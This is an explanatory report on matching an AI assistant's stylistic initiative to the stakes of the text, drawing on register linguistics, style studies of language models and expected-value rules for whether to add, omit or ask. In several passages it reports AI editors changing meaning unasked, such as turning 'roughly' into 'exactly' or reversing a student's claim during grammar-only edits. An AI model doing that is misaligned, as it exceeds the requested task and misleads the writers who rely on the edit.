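# Matching an AI assistant's stylistic freedom to the stakes of what it writes

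## Register, stakes and unrequested style

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program built on a large language model that writes text on request. A request rarely specifies everything about the text. Someone who asks when a bill is due hasn't said whether the answer should be one line or five, sound friendly, or have a heading. The assistant has to make these choices, and one that pleases readers in one kind of text can do damage in another.

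*Register* is the variety of language that suits a situation. Linguists who follow Michael Halliday say it depends on the subject, the people involved and the medium. A nurse might tell a colleague "his pressure's dropping" but record the same fact as "BP 90/60" in the notes, because the audience and the medium are different. Registers have no sharp boundaries, so "formal" and "informal" are only rough labels.

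*Stakes* are how much is lost, by whom and how reversibly, if people misread the text or take it badly. Someone who misreads a lunch invitation may have a wasted walk, but misreading a dosage label can kill a person who had no part in writing it. High stakes don't always call for plain prose. A eulogy matters a great deal to the people in the room, and it would fail if it were written like a dosage label.

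*Stylistic initiative* is any unrequested choice of tone, wording, structure or ornament that the assistant makes, such as putting a packing list under bold headings when the user asked for its total weight. *Latitude* is how much stylistic initiative is acceptable in a given piece of text. It ranges from none in a form's postcode field to plenty in a birthday toast. A *flourish* is an unrequested stylistic addition that the task does not need, like a rocket emoji after a booking number. Many unrequested choices are not flourishes, such as paragraph breaks in a long answer, which readers need.

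### One fact in four texts

Suppose a company wants its customers to pay 30 days after invoice. An assistant might have to write that down in any of these places:

| Where | Plain version |
| --- | --- |
| Chat reply | You have 30 days from the invoice date, so an invoice dated 1 March is due on 31 March. |
| Comment beside a constant (a fixed value) in code | `PAYMENT_TERM_DAYS = 30  # counted from the invoice date` |
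| Line in a board paper | Standard terms: customers pay 30 days after the invoice date. |
| Contract clause | The Customer shall pay each invoice within 30 days after the invoice date. |

Now add the same small flourish to each: "the clock starts ticking when the invoice lands".

It does almost no harm in the chat, because the due date is in the same message and a puzzled customer can ask again.

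It defeats the purpose of the comment beside the constant. A programmer reads that comment to learn which date the program counts from, but it now mentions both the date on the invoice and the day the invoice arrives, so she has to read the calculation to find out which is right. If she builds on the wrong one, every customer gets reminders on the wrong day until somebody notices.

The harm to the board paper is different. Directors spend only a few seconds on such a line, and the image of a ticking clock suggests that late payment is a problem, though nobody has argued that it is. A director who works out the cash position from arrival dates will also get a slightly different figure from the finance team's.

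The flourish does real harm in the contract, because the payment period now has two possible start dates. An invoice dated 1 March that arrives on 6 March is due on 31 March under the original wording and on 5 April under the added words. If late payment carries interest, the parties can dispute five days' interest on every such invoice, and a lawyer will presume that the extra words have a purpose. Once both parties have signed, neither can correct the clause alone.

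### Five kinds of initiative

*Ornament* means metaphor, humour and emoji. Most of it only annoys the reader. A thumbs-up emoji beside the constant is a brief distraction, but it doesn't change the number. Metaphor is riskier because it replaces a literal statement with an approximate one. For example, "lands" proved a poor substitute for "is dated".

*Tone* means warmth and enthusiasm, such as congratulating the customer on a great question at the start of a reply. This too is mostly just annoying, but it becomes a more serious problem when the warm wording implies a judgement. If the assistant writes "a generous 30 days" for a board, it implies that the terms are lenient, which may be the question the board is meeting to decide.

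*Structure* means headings, bullets and length. When it does harm, it usually wastes the reader's time. It can also change the meaning when a sentence is split into bullets and loses the word that connected its parts. For example, if "pay within 30 days unless the goods are faulty" becomes one bullet for "30-day payment" and another for "faulty goods", the reader can no longer tell that the second is an exception to the first.

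Many people learned at school to avoid repeating a word by finding a new one. This habit, *variation of wording*, can easily alter meaning. Changing "invoice" to "bill" may do little harm, but a "statement" is a different document that lists everything a customer owes. In a non-leap year, changing "30 days" to "a month" moves the due date of an invoice dated 1 February from 3 March to 1 March.

Researchers also categorize style in other ways. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a benchmark of how well automatic scorers of AI answers adapt to different people's preferences, uses four families of style: verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. In this report, verbosity falls under structure, warmth under tone, and reading difficulty mostly under wording. Confidence is harder to place because the benchmark measures it by the presence or absence of hedges such as "might" and "possibly", and a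 hedge is part of what a sentence claims. An assistant that removes a hedge to sound more assured has changed the content.

The fifth kind, changes to text that nobody asked to have changed, is the most dangerous, because the person who asked for something else has no reason to check there. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives an example from scientific editing, in which a draft reports "roughly 1.5 percent" water by weight and an AI editor changes it to "exactly 1.5 percent" without any new measurement. If the true value is 1.49 percent, the draft is correct but the edit is false. The change is easy to spot with the two versions side by side, but much harder if the editor then rewrites the surrounding passage to agree with the new claim.

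*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared AI revisions of 86 student essays with the students' own revisions. The essays, about self-driving cars, were written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and each came with comments from a human expert. Three small commercial models revised the same first drafts as the students. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students did, and all in a similar direction, as measured by software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The changes were sizeable even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

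In one of those grammar edits, a student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. The model changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the reverse, and removed the "perhaps". The models also received the expert's comments, some of which concerned content, so the instruction to "fix only the grammar" came with advice to do more. But that advice can't fully explain the changes, because the models' shifts in emotional language got larger when the researchers withheld the comments.

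OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, instructed them to make only the requested changes when translating or reformatting a text. In a live chat, the assistant might tell the user that something else looks wrong and let them decide what to do.

### Who gives the instructions

The *lab* is the company that trains the model and publishes rules for its behaviour. Much of its influence comes before any conversation starts. Anthropic says *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes what Claude does. OpenAI replaced its 2025 rules on 29 October 2026, and the new version drops most of the style rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Most of the remaining rules are *defaults*, meaning what the assistant does unless told otherwise.

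The *operator* is the business or person that builds a product on the model. The operator usually writes the *system prompt*, standing instructions placed before the conversation that users typically never see. An accounting firm's system prompt might ask for two-sentence answers with no emoji. OpenAI calls the operator a "developer". In its 2025 rules, the developer's standing instructions go in "developer messages", while "system messages" come from OpenAI itself. A lab can also be the operator of its own product. OpenAI's system prompt for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, reproduced in its *Where the goblins came from* (2026), included the line "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." That instruction is fine for a chat about black holes but would be odd for drafting a payment clause.

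The *user* is the person making the request, who can settle a question of style by saying what they want. Some products also store a user's preferences. For example, the system prompt that Anthropic published for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, mentions saved preferences on tone and formatting. When OpenAI announced its new rules, it said that the lab sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The Decoder reported that Anthropic's constitution names the same three parties.

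The *document* itself is a fourth influence, but as evidence of what the user wants, not as a source of instructions. A contract with forty clauses already has a *house style*, the written conventions of an organisation, a document or a code base, and a forty-first clause ought to match. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, quoted text had no authority by default, so the assistant would have no duty to obey a line in a pasted contract telling it to answer in verse. Contextual cues do, however, override the weakest rules in OpenAI's scheme, which the company calls guidelines, even without an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that this was still true after the October revision. If every duty in the contract uses "shall", the assistant therefore has good reason to use "shall" in the new clause, even though nobody mentioned it.

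### How preference training gives a model its habits

Often none of these sources covers a point of style. The assistant then falls back on habit, much of which comes from *preference training*.

To train an assistant this way, a lab has its model produce several answers to the same request, and people, or another model standing in for them, rate the answers or pick the better one. In the classic version, the lab uses those judgements to build a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the rating an answer would get, and then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. A newer version adjusts the assistant directly on the judgements, without a reward model. Either way, the assistant picks up whatever the well-rated answers had in common, including features that no rater consciously looked for.

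Length is one such feature. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who first reported how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity. They then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. The survey had no questions about length or layout. Yet among answers to the same prompt, features of length and layout were at least as strongly associated with the scores as the text measures the researchers had designed to represent the seven qualities. This may not reflect a preference for length itself, because longer answers may contain more information. The ratings also date from late 2023, when the median answer was 57 words, so longer answers were probably often better. Participants who asked in writing for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, which suggests that a concrete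 complaint is more useful to a lab than a statement of general priorities.

Other work suggests the same. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites findings that much of the measured gain from preference training comes from longer responses, and that raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes the preference for structure to raters being disproportionately technical and educated, since such people tend to rate well-organised prose higher. This is plausible, but it explains headings better than emojis.

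The people in Chen and colleagues' data were rating chat conversations that were open-ended, about their values, or about a controversial topic. A lab can learn very little about how to write contracts or code from the bulleted answers they liked. Habits can also spread beyond the setting where training rewarded them, as OpenAI discovered when a playful style meant for one personality spread to the others.

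### Two opposite errors

An assistant can decorate text that must be plain, as with the ticking clock in the contract. It can also write dull text where lively writing is needed, and people who have just suffered from the first error are prone to ask for the second.

OpenAI's 2025 rules illustrate flattening with a user who wants a tweet announcing 40 percent off all baked goods for Mother's Day. OpenAI marked the answer "40% off on baked goods this Mother's Day!" as a violation. It is accurate, brief and plain, but it adds nothing to what the user had typed. The answers OpenAI preferred made jokes about being Mom's favourite. The user hadn't asked for a joke, but a tweet advertising baked goods has room for one.

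Models also tend to flatten personal writing. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), researchers gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and tracked 13 markers of personal voice, including contractions and first-person wording. All three models pushed all 13 markers in the same direction. An explicit instruction to preserve the author's voice made the changes smaller but left their direction mostly unchanged.

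Writers may not object to style they didn't request. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to an assistant. Those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without an assistant found theirs, but were about as satisfied with the result. Access was random, but participants chose how heavily to use the assistant, so part of the gap may reflect the kind of person who relies on one heavily. Still, a lab that asked these writers only whether they were satisfied would have missed the differences in creativity and voice.

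The student essays suggest that the two errors can occur together, so correcting one need not correct the other. When instructed to make minimal edits, the models increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent and cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. Students revising their own work typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. The models' edits made the prose both more ornate and less personal. Asking such a model for fewer adjectives might well reduce them, but it would not restore the writer's "I".

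## Working out what register the text calls for

An assistant adding a clause to a contract can follow the wording of the existing clauses, such as their use of "shall". Most requests come with less guidance. If somebody asks for "a note about the lift", the assistant first has to decide what sort of note to write. Two linguists' accounts of register are useful here. Michael Halliday describes the situation that a text belongs to, and Douglas Biber measures the language of the text itself.

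### Halliday's field, tenor and mode

*Halliday's model of register revisited and explored* notes that Halliday's terms for the subject, the people and the medium are *field*, *tenor* and *mode*. Field includes the activity as well as the subject. Tenor also covers people's roles, status and relationships to each other. Mode is the part that language plays, including whether people speak or write it.

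Each variable tends to affect a different aspect of the language. Field mostly affects what the text names and describes. Tenor affects how the writer addresses the reader, and mode affects how the parts of the text connect and how much it can leave unsaid because the context supplies it.

When a lift breaks down in a block of flats, the manager tapes a notice to its door: "Out of order. Please use the stairs." She doesn't need to identify the lift, because the notice is on it (mode). She texts a neighbour she knows well, "Lift's dead again, sorry" (tenor). The engineer writes in the maintenance log, "Car stopped between floors 2 and 3, door interlock open", because he is repairing the lift, not trying to use it (field).

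The log differs from the notice in more than its field, since other engineers will read it, perhaps months later and in an office. The three variables usually change together like this, so an assistant that knows one can often guess the other two, though it will sometimes guess wrong.

Registers have no sharp boundaries, so it helps that Biber's method can place a text on several scales without having to assign it to a single category.

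### Biber's scores

In 1988 Biber counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in texts from 23 registers. The features included contractions, past-tense verbs and *nominalisations* (nouns made from other words, such as "development"). He then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find features that rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in contracts.

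Each group of features forms a *dimension*. A feature's *loading* measures how strongly it is associated with the dimension, and is negative if the feature gets rarer as the others get more common. The examples in this table come from Biber's loadings, as reprinted in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026).

| Dimension | High score | Low score |
| --- | --- | --- |
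| 1 | Involved: contractions, "I" and "you", present tense | Informational: nouns, long words, adjectives before nouns |
| 2 | Narrative: past tense, "he", "she" and "they" | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Explicit reference: relative clauses, nominalisations | Dependent on the situation: words for time and place, such as "here" |
| 4 | Openly persuasive: "must", "will", "if" clauses | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract: passives, linking words such as "therefore" | Not abstract |
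| 6 | Composed on the spot, as in speech: "that" clauses after verbs | Tightly planned |

To score a text on one dimension, an analyst takes three steps.

1. Count each feature and convert the count to a rate per 1,000 words, so that long and short texts are comparable.
2. Standardise each rate. Subtract the feature's average rate in a reference collection of texts, then divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rate varies from text to text. A result of +1 means one standard deviation above average. Without this step nouns, which turn up in almost every sentence, would swamp contractions.
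3. Add the standardised values of the features with positive loadings and subtract those of the features with negative loadings.

The University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* gives this method. Nieth and colleagues describe a variant that also multiplies each value by its loading, so features closely tied to the dimension count more.

The numbers in this example are invented. A resident asks an assistant to polish a 400-word email to her neighbours about the lift, and the polished version is also 400 words long. The table uses only four of the more than two dozen features in Dimension 1, and all rates are per 1,000 words.

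| Feature (sign of loading) | Reference average | Standard deviation | Original rate | Original, standardised | Polished rate | Polished, standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractions (+) | 15 | 10 | 30 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Second-person pronouns (+) | 10 | 10 | 25 | +1.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Nouns (−) | 200 | 40 | 180 | −0.5 | 240 | +1.0 |
| Adjectives before nouns (−) | 60 | 20 | 40 | −1.0 | 80 | +1.0 |

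The original has 12 contractions in 400 words, or 30 per 1,000. That is 15 above the average, which divided by 10 gives +1.5. The original's score is 1.5 + 1.5 − (−0.5) − (−1.0) = 4.5. Subtracting a negative number adds to the total, so having few nouns raises the email's score. The polished version scores −1.5 + 0 − 1.0 − 1.0 = −3.5, which is eight points closer to the informational end.

Whether either score is good depends on who the email is for. If emails between these neighbours usually score about 4, the assistant has moved this one into the wrong register. But if the email was going to the building's insurer, the polish may have improved it.

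Real edits can shift a text in the same direction. In the experiment on money and happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays written with a model had about half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, 14 percent more nouns, and 33 percent more adjectives. Fewer uses of "I" and more nouns both lower a text's score on Dimension 1.

The method has limits as a way to check an assistant's work. Nieth and colleagues trust the counts only in texts of about 400 words or more, so it can't judge a single clause or a code comment. It also doesn't detect most changes of meaning. Replacing "invoice" with "statement" hardly changes any score, because both words are nouns.

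### The cues in a request

Before there is a draft to score, the assistant has only the request and whatever came with it. These cues fall into five kinds, listed here from strongest to weakest. The order is based on how directly each kind bears on the text the user wants, not on experiments.

1. *An explicit request for a style.* "Write it for a ten-year-old" settles the tenor outright. Such requests mislead when they are vague, since "make it professional" could mean a bank's letter or a plumber's quote. They can also cover less than they seem to. A user who asks for a contract clause "in plain English, so I can follow it" may want a plain explanation and an untouched clause.
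2. *A sample, or the text around the gap.* Three earlier entries in a maintenance log show the right length, tense and vocabulary, which the user might struggle to describe. But people paste text for many reasons. Somebody who pastes a furious letter from a tenant probably wants a reply to it, and not a furious one.
3. *The destination*, meaning the file type, the form or the recipient. A form field with room for 60 characters rules out a greeting. A file of Python code calls for a programmer's register, except in the error messages that customers will read.
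4. *The named genre.* "Limerick" fixes nearly everything about a text, including the number of lines. "Report" fixes very little, because a child's book report and an accident report share hardly more than the word.
5. *The user's own tone.* This is good evidence of how the user likes to be spoken to and poor evidence of how a document should sound.

It is easy to give the user's tone too much weight when choosing a register, because every message has a tone. Someone might write, "hey can u do me a will, nothing fancy, everything to my sister". The assistant's covering reply can be just as relaxed, but the will itself needs to be formal. Another user might write, "I should be obliged if you would furnish a limerick for Mr Patel's retirement." Despite the formal request, this user wants five silly lines and would be disappointed with a dignified tribute.

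Halliday's concept of tenor, the relationship between the people communicating, explains why a will shouldn't be written in the register of the chat where the user requests it. The chat is between the user and the assistant, but the will is addressed to executors and perhaps a court, who will read it after the user has died and can't explain it. An assistant that puts a reply and a document in the same answer is writing two texts, and often needs two registers. It also has to interpret "nothing fancy" as an explicit request about the will, where it most likely means few provisions, not casual English.

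### How closely models match a register

Most experiments give the model a strong cue and then measure what it writes. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave a very strong one in *Do LLMs write like humans?*. They took 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. They gave a model about the first 500 words of each and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. Then they counted 66 of Biber's features in the model's continuation and in the human's original one.

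OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as human writers did, and nominalisations 2.1 times as often. The researchers' example of a participial clause is "leaning on his agility" in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". The word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of GPT-4o's outputs. It is more of a problem in a news report or an academic paper, where it is conspicuous, than in a novel, where nobody would notice it.

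The experiment also included base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. An *instruction-tuned* model, like nearly every assistant, has had further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. The base models used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned models were further from those rates. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

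Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models, in English and Czech, with a more careful baseline. They measured each model's shift against the natural variation between the two parts of the human texts. In the human-written English texts, the second part scored on average 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than the first, so it would be unfair to blame a model for a drift of that size.

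Most models still moved English texts towards the informational end of Dimension 1. They reproduced narrative style fairly well and did worst on Dimension 3, where the researchers report a consistent shift towards explicit reference. Their table reverses the two ends of Dimension 3 compared with Biber's loadings, which leaves some doubt about the direction of the shift. But explicit reference fits the extra nominalisations that Reinhart and colleagues counted.

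A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts in English, with a shift about as large as the natural difference between two parts of a human text. No model came that close in Czech, where the best result was about as far off as the worst English ones. An operator who tests style only in English may therefore miss larger shifts in other languages.

Milička and colleagues also varied two settings that operators control. Temperature, which sets how random the model's word choice is, had no systematic effect on style, but the system prompt had a large effect. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in a style closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short prompt. The long prompt changed how the model wrote every genre in the test, though it gave no guidance on any of them.

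Both studies have a weakness as tests of inference, because a model given 500 words of sample text can carry on the pattern without working out what kind of text it is. Nieth and colleagues therefore described the situation instead. For a conversation, they told the model the speakers' ages, jobs and relationship, where they were and what they were discussing. For a news story, they gave it a one-sentence summary. They tested seven openly available models on conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, fiction and news. For each register, they measured how far a model's collection of texts was from the human collection and compared this with the distance between two sets of human texts.

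Every model fell outside the human range in every register. The gap was far wider for conversation than for how-to articles, and all the invented conversations were less involved than real ones. Adding one to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little.

The models' ranking also varied by register. Models from Alibaba's Qwen family came closest for conversation, fiction and news, while the Swiss model Apertus 70B did best on academic introductions and how-to articles. An operator choosing a model to draft technical papers would have learned little from how it chats. Rewording the prompt and changing its tone did not affect the ranking for conversation, the only register in which the researchers checked this.

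These results come from older or fairly small models, and the usual style of models has changed since. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared the vocabulary of six models from 2024 with that of six from 2026. The older models used more abstract nouns and a more formal, academic style. Most of the newer ones made more use of "because", "truth", "real", "but" and "not", and probably used more contractions. This brisk, argumentative style suits a maintenance log no better than the older one did, but a checklist written in 2024 to catch heavy nouns may miss it.

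### Imitating one writer

Users often want the text to sound like them, which is a narrower goal than matching a register. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using news, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 ordinary writers. A model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another of their texts, and had to write that text. Separate software then assessed whether the model's version and the original had the same author.

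The software passed 95 to 97 percent of the news articles, about 96 percent of the emails, 50 to 66 percent of the Reddit posts and 17 to 21 percent of the blogs. Almost none of the news score came from imitating anyone, since models that saw only the summary and no samples still passed 93 to 94 percent of the time. Journalists tend to stick to their own subjects, and the software may well have recognised the subject. The samples helped more with emails, raising the rate from about 85 percent to about 96 percent.

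The researchers tried between two and ten writing samples and found that adding more barely helped. Picking samples on the same topic as the new text made results worse, and the pass rate for emails fell from 95 to 81 percent. The researchers suspect that a narrow set of samples shows less of the writer's range. A user who wants an assistant to learn her style may do better to paste five varied emails than five on one topic.

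Newer models haven't solved the problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, which should make imitation easier. Each of six models read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if it was as close to the samples as two texts by the same person normally are to each other.

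| Model | Successful imitations |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini got its score largely by copying. With the simpler prompt, the researchers found 743 exact sentence matches between its reviews and the samples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same humans. In one near-copy, Gemini kept a reviewer's joke but replaced the brand "Proctor-Silex" with "off-brand torture device". A second prompt included explicit style guidance and a strong instruction not to copy, but Gemini still produced 690 exact matches. The guidance raised Claude's success rate from 2 to 3 percent, while Grok's fell from 3 percent to zero.

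These failures make ordinary work look harder than it is, because an assistant can write a decent board paper without passing for a particular person. But they do show that including a sample in the prompt doesn't guarantee a match. A match that looks very good is worth checking for sentences copied from the sample.

### Failing to recognise a register, or recognising it and missing

An assistant can get the register wrong because it misunderstands the situation or because it falls back on habit. Asked for a maintenance log entry, it might fail to recognise what a log is and write a friendly apology to residents. Or it might recognise the log, use the right terms and length, and still end with "ensuring a safe and seamless experience for all residents". A better description of the situation could fix the first mistake but would do little for the second, because the assistant already understood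 the situation.

For the models in these studies, the evidence points mostly to habit rather than a failure to recognise the register, because the researchers had all but told them which register to use. Reinhart's and Milička's teams supplied a long sample, and even Nieth and colleagues, who wanted the model to infer the register, opened one prompt with "You are the author of a wikiHow article."

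The errors are also similar across registers. In Nieth and colleagues' results, almost every model overused nominalisations and present participial clauses in all five registers; the main exception was Qwen's fiction. If the models were mistaking conversations for essays and essays for stories, their errors would differ between registers. The comparison with base models supports the same reading. Llama's base versions could pick up a register from the sample and keep to it, but the tuned versions, given the same sample, moved towards a style of their own, probably because of their later training, which includes preference training.

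*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) instead attributes ChatGPT's dense, noun-heavy prose to the fact that the program has no need to communicate and can't tell what the people it is talking to need. That would be a failure to recognize what register the text calls for. But a base model has no more need to communicate than a tuned one, and it writes more like a human, so this can't explain the gap between them.

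Habit doesn't explain every mistake in register. In Nieth and colleagues' conversations, all the models overused constructions like "the man to whom I spoke", which people rarely say aloud. Most of the models also wrote academic introductions that read more like stories than the human ones did. Mistakes like these, tied to one register, suggest that a model can name a register without having learned well what it sounds like.

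None of these experiments used a request with conflicting cues, like the casual message about a will, so they can't show how often assistants misread such requests. A developer can get a rough idea by asking the model, before it drafts anything, who will read the text, what they will use it for and where it will appear. If the answers are wrong, the request needs more context. If the model correctly names an executor and a probate court but still drafts a chatty will, more context is unlikely to help.

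## Judging the stakes and deciding whether to add, leave out or ask

An assistant that recognises a document as a will knows which register to write in, but it still has to judge how much harm a badly chosen phrase could do. That depends mostly on what happens to the text after the chat. Five questions cover most cases, and the request or attached files often contain the answers.

- Who will rely on the text? A user who finds a reply puzzling can ask again. A tenant who gets a letter about her deposit can't, and she may know less about deposits than the landlord who requested the letter.
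- Do the words themselves have an effect? Most sentences only describe something. But a contract clause creates a duty, a nurse gives the dose on the chart, and a computer runs a command exactly as somebody typed it.
- Can anybody undo a mistake? An editor can correct a web page in a minute. Nobody can correct 10,000 leaflets once they have gone through letterboxes.
- Will a person check the text first? "My solicitor will look this over" lowers the stakes, provided the solicitor reads every line. An assistant that sends emails by itself has no such check.
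- How far will the text travel? A mistake in a template reaches every customer who gets the letter. This is the hardest question to answer from context, because people paste chat replies into other documents without telling the assistant.

A single wrong answer can do serious harm even if only one person reads it. An electrician, for example, may die if a message telling him which circuit is off is wrong.

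In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a longer list of 17 "impact factors" to generate high-stakes and low-stakes examples. Several match the questions above, including permanent harm, mass impact and lack of expertise. The list also includes "overtrust in automated authority", which is a reason not to rely on a check by someone who assumes the machine is right.

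### A casual dose and a formal toast

A father asks an assistant to "text the babysitter about Ella's medicine, 5 ml at 7, keep it breezy". A best man asks for a wedding toast in a grand, old-fashioned style. A mistake in the text could do far more harm than one in the toast, even though the toast is far more formal.

| Question | Message about the dose | Wedding toast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who relies on it? | A babysitter, on behalf of a child | Nobody has to act on it |
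| Do the words have an effect? | Yes, the babysitter measures out what it says | They get people to raise a glass |
| Can anybody undo a mistake? | Not once the child has swallowed it | Not once he has said it, though guests forget most slips |
| Will a person check it? | The father, if he reads it before sending | The best man, when he rehearses |
| How far will it travel? | One phone | 120 guests, and perhaps a video |

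An assistant writing to a babysitter can be casual, but it should state any medicine dose exactly. "Hi Sam! Ella has 5 ml of her medicine at 7, then bed. Have fun x" is a good message, and its greeting and kiss put nobody at risk. "A spoonful" would suit the tone as well as "5 ml", but a teaspoon holds 5 ml and a tablespoon about 15, so Sam could give Ella three times the right dose.

The toast carries some risk too. A clumsy metaphor would only make the guests groan, but a joke about the groom's former girlfriend could spoil the day. So it helps to judge the stakes of particular words as well as of the whole document.

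### When a flourish is worth adding

Once the assistant has a rough idea of the stakes, it can treat a flourish as a bet. Suppose that the flourish brings a benefit *b* if it is welcome and a cost *c* if it isn't, and that the probability of a welcome is *p*. Leaving it out scores zero. The expected value of adding it is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is above zero when *pb* is greater than *c* − *pc*. Moving *pc* to the other side gives *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, so the assistant should add the flourish only when

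*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

The values in this table are invented, to show how the rule works.

| Text | *b* | *c* | Threshold for *p* | Value of adding when *p* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat reply | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Contract clause | 1 | 200 | 200/201, about 0.995 | 0.6 − 80 = −79.4 |

In the chat, an unwelcome flourish does about as much harm as a welcome one does good, so a 60 percent chance that the user would like a joke is enough to justify one. In the contract, the harm is 200 times the benefit, so a 60 percent chance is far too low.

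### When to ask instead

The assistant could also ask the user. Suppose that *q* is the burden of asking, mostly the user's time and attention, and that the answer is reliable. The assistant then adds the flourish only if the user wants it, so the expected value of asking is *pb* − *q*.

For the contract at *p* = 0.6, asking is worth 0.6 − *q* and a plain clause is worth zero, so asking is better only if *q* is below 0.6. Raising the cost *c* from 200 to 2 million wouldn't change this comparison, because the plain clause already avoids that cost.

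Even 0.6 is a generous limit, since few people want a metaphor in a payment clause. If *p* were 0.05, asking would be worthwhile only if the inconvenience to the user were less than 0.05. Stopping to read the question and type "no thanks" probably inconveniences her more than the metaphor could have helped her, so a plain default is usually better than a question about ornament.

In the chat, asking is only better than adding the joke if *q* is below 0.4, but approving a joke in advance rarely makes people enjoy it more.

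*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a similar three-way choice in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that he wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. The two boundaries lie where neighbouring options have equal expected value. For a flourish, the boundary between leaving it out and asking is *q*/*b*, and the boundary between asking and adding it is 1 − *q*/*c*, where *q* is the burden of asking, *b* is the benefit of a wanted flourish and *c* is the harm of an unwanted one. If *q* is at least as large as *b*, asking is never the best option.

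Doubts about substance are different because there is often no plain version to fall back on. Suppose a user wants payment "within 30 days" and the assistant is 90 percent sure that she means from the invoice date. The clause needs a start date. If a wrong guess would do 200 units of harm, the expected harm from guessing is 0.1 × 200 = 20 units, so a question is worth asking if it does less harm than that. This limit rises with the stakes.

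People seem to decide whether to ask in roughly this way. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks there are. When the list was long, participants asked what the customer wanted more often if they couldn't guess. When it was short, not knowing made no clear difference, and they more often just named everything. A plain clause, like naming every drink on a short list, is a safe answer that makes the question unnecessary.

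In a second experiment, with 120 people, a friend gave an ambiguous instruction. Participants were more inclined to ask, and less inclined to go ahead, when a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer than when it meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet. How serious a mistake would be had a smaller effect than whether there was any uncertainty.

Some questions about substance aren't worth asking. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), information has no positive value if no answer would change what the assistant believes, may do or should do. For example, asking whether 30 days means calendar days is pointless if the contract's definitions already settle it. Long questions are also more of a burden than short ones. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this with a penalty that starts to rise once the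 question or the user's answer exceeds a word limit.

An assistant can sometimes avoid interrupting the user by doing less. When LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. An assistant could likewise draft the payment clause, leave a marked gap for the start date, and mention the gap in its reply. This works only if somebody will fill the gap before signing, so the fourth question about stakes applies here too.

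In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the quantities in a rule like this one. Before each turn, the model listed possible questions, generated possible answers, and asked the best question only if the expected improvement exceeded the burden of asking it. The researchers tested this on guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a patient, worth 10.

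With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method asked roughly four questions per animal and seven per patient. In one example with the same penalty, it stopped earlier on the animal and later on the patient than a method that asks until the model is 90 percent confident. The confidence method stopped too soon on the patient and got the diagnosis wrong.

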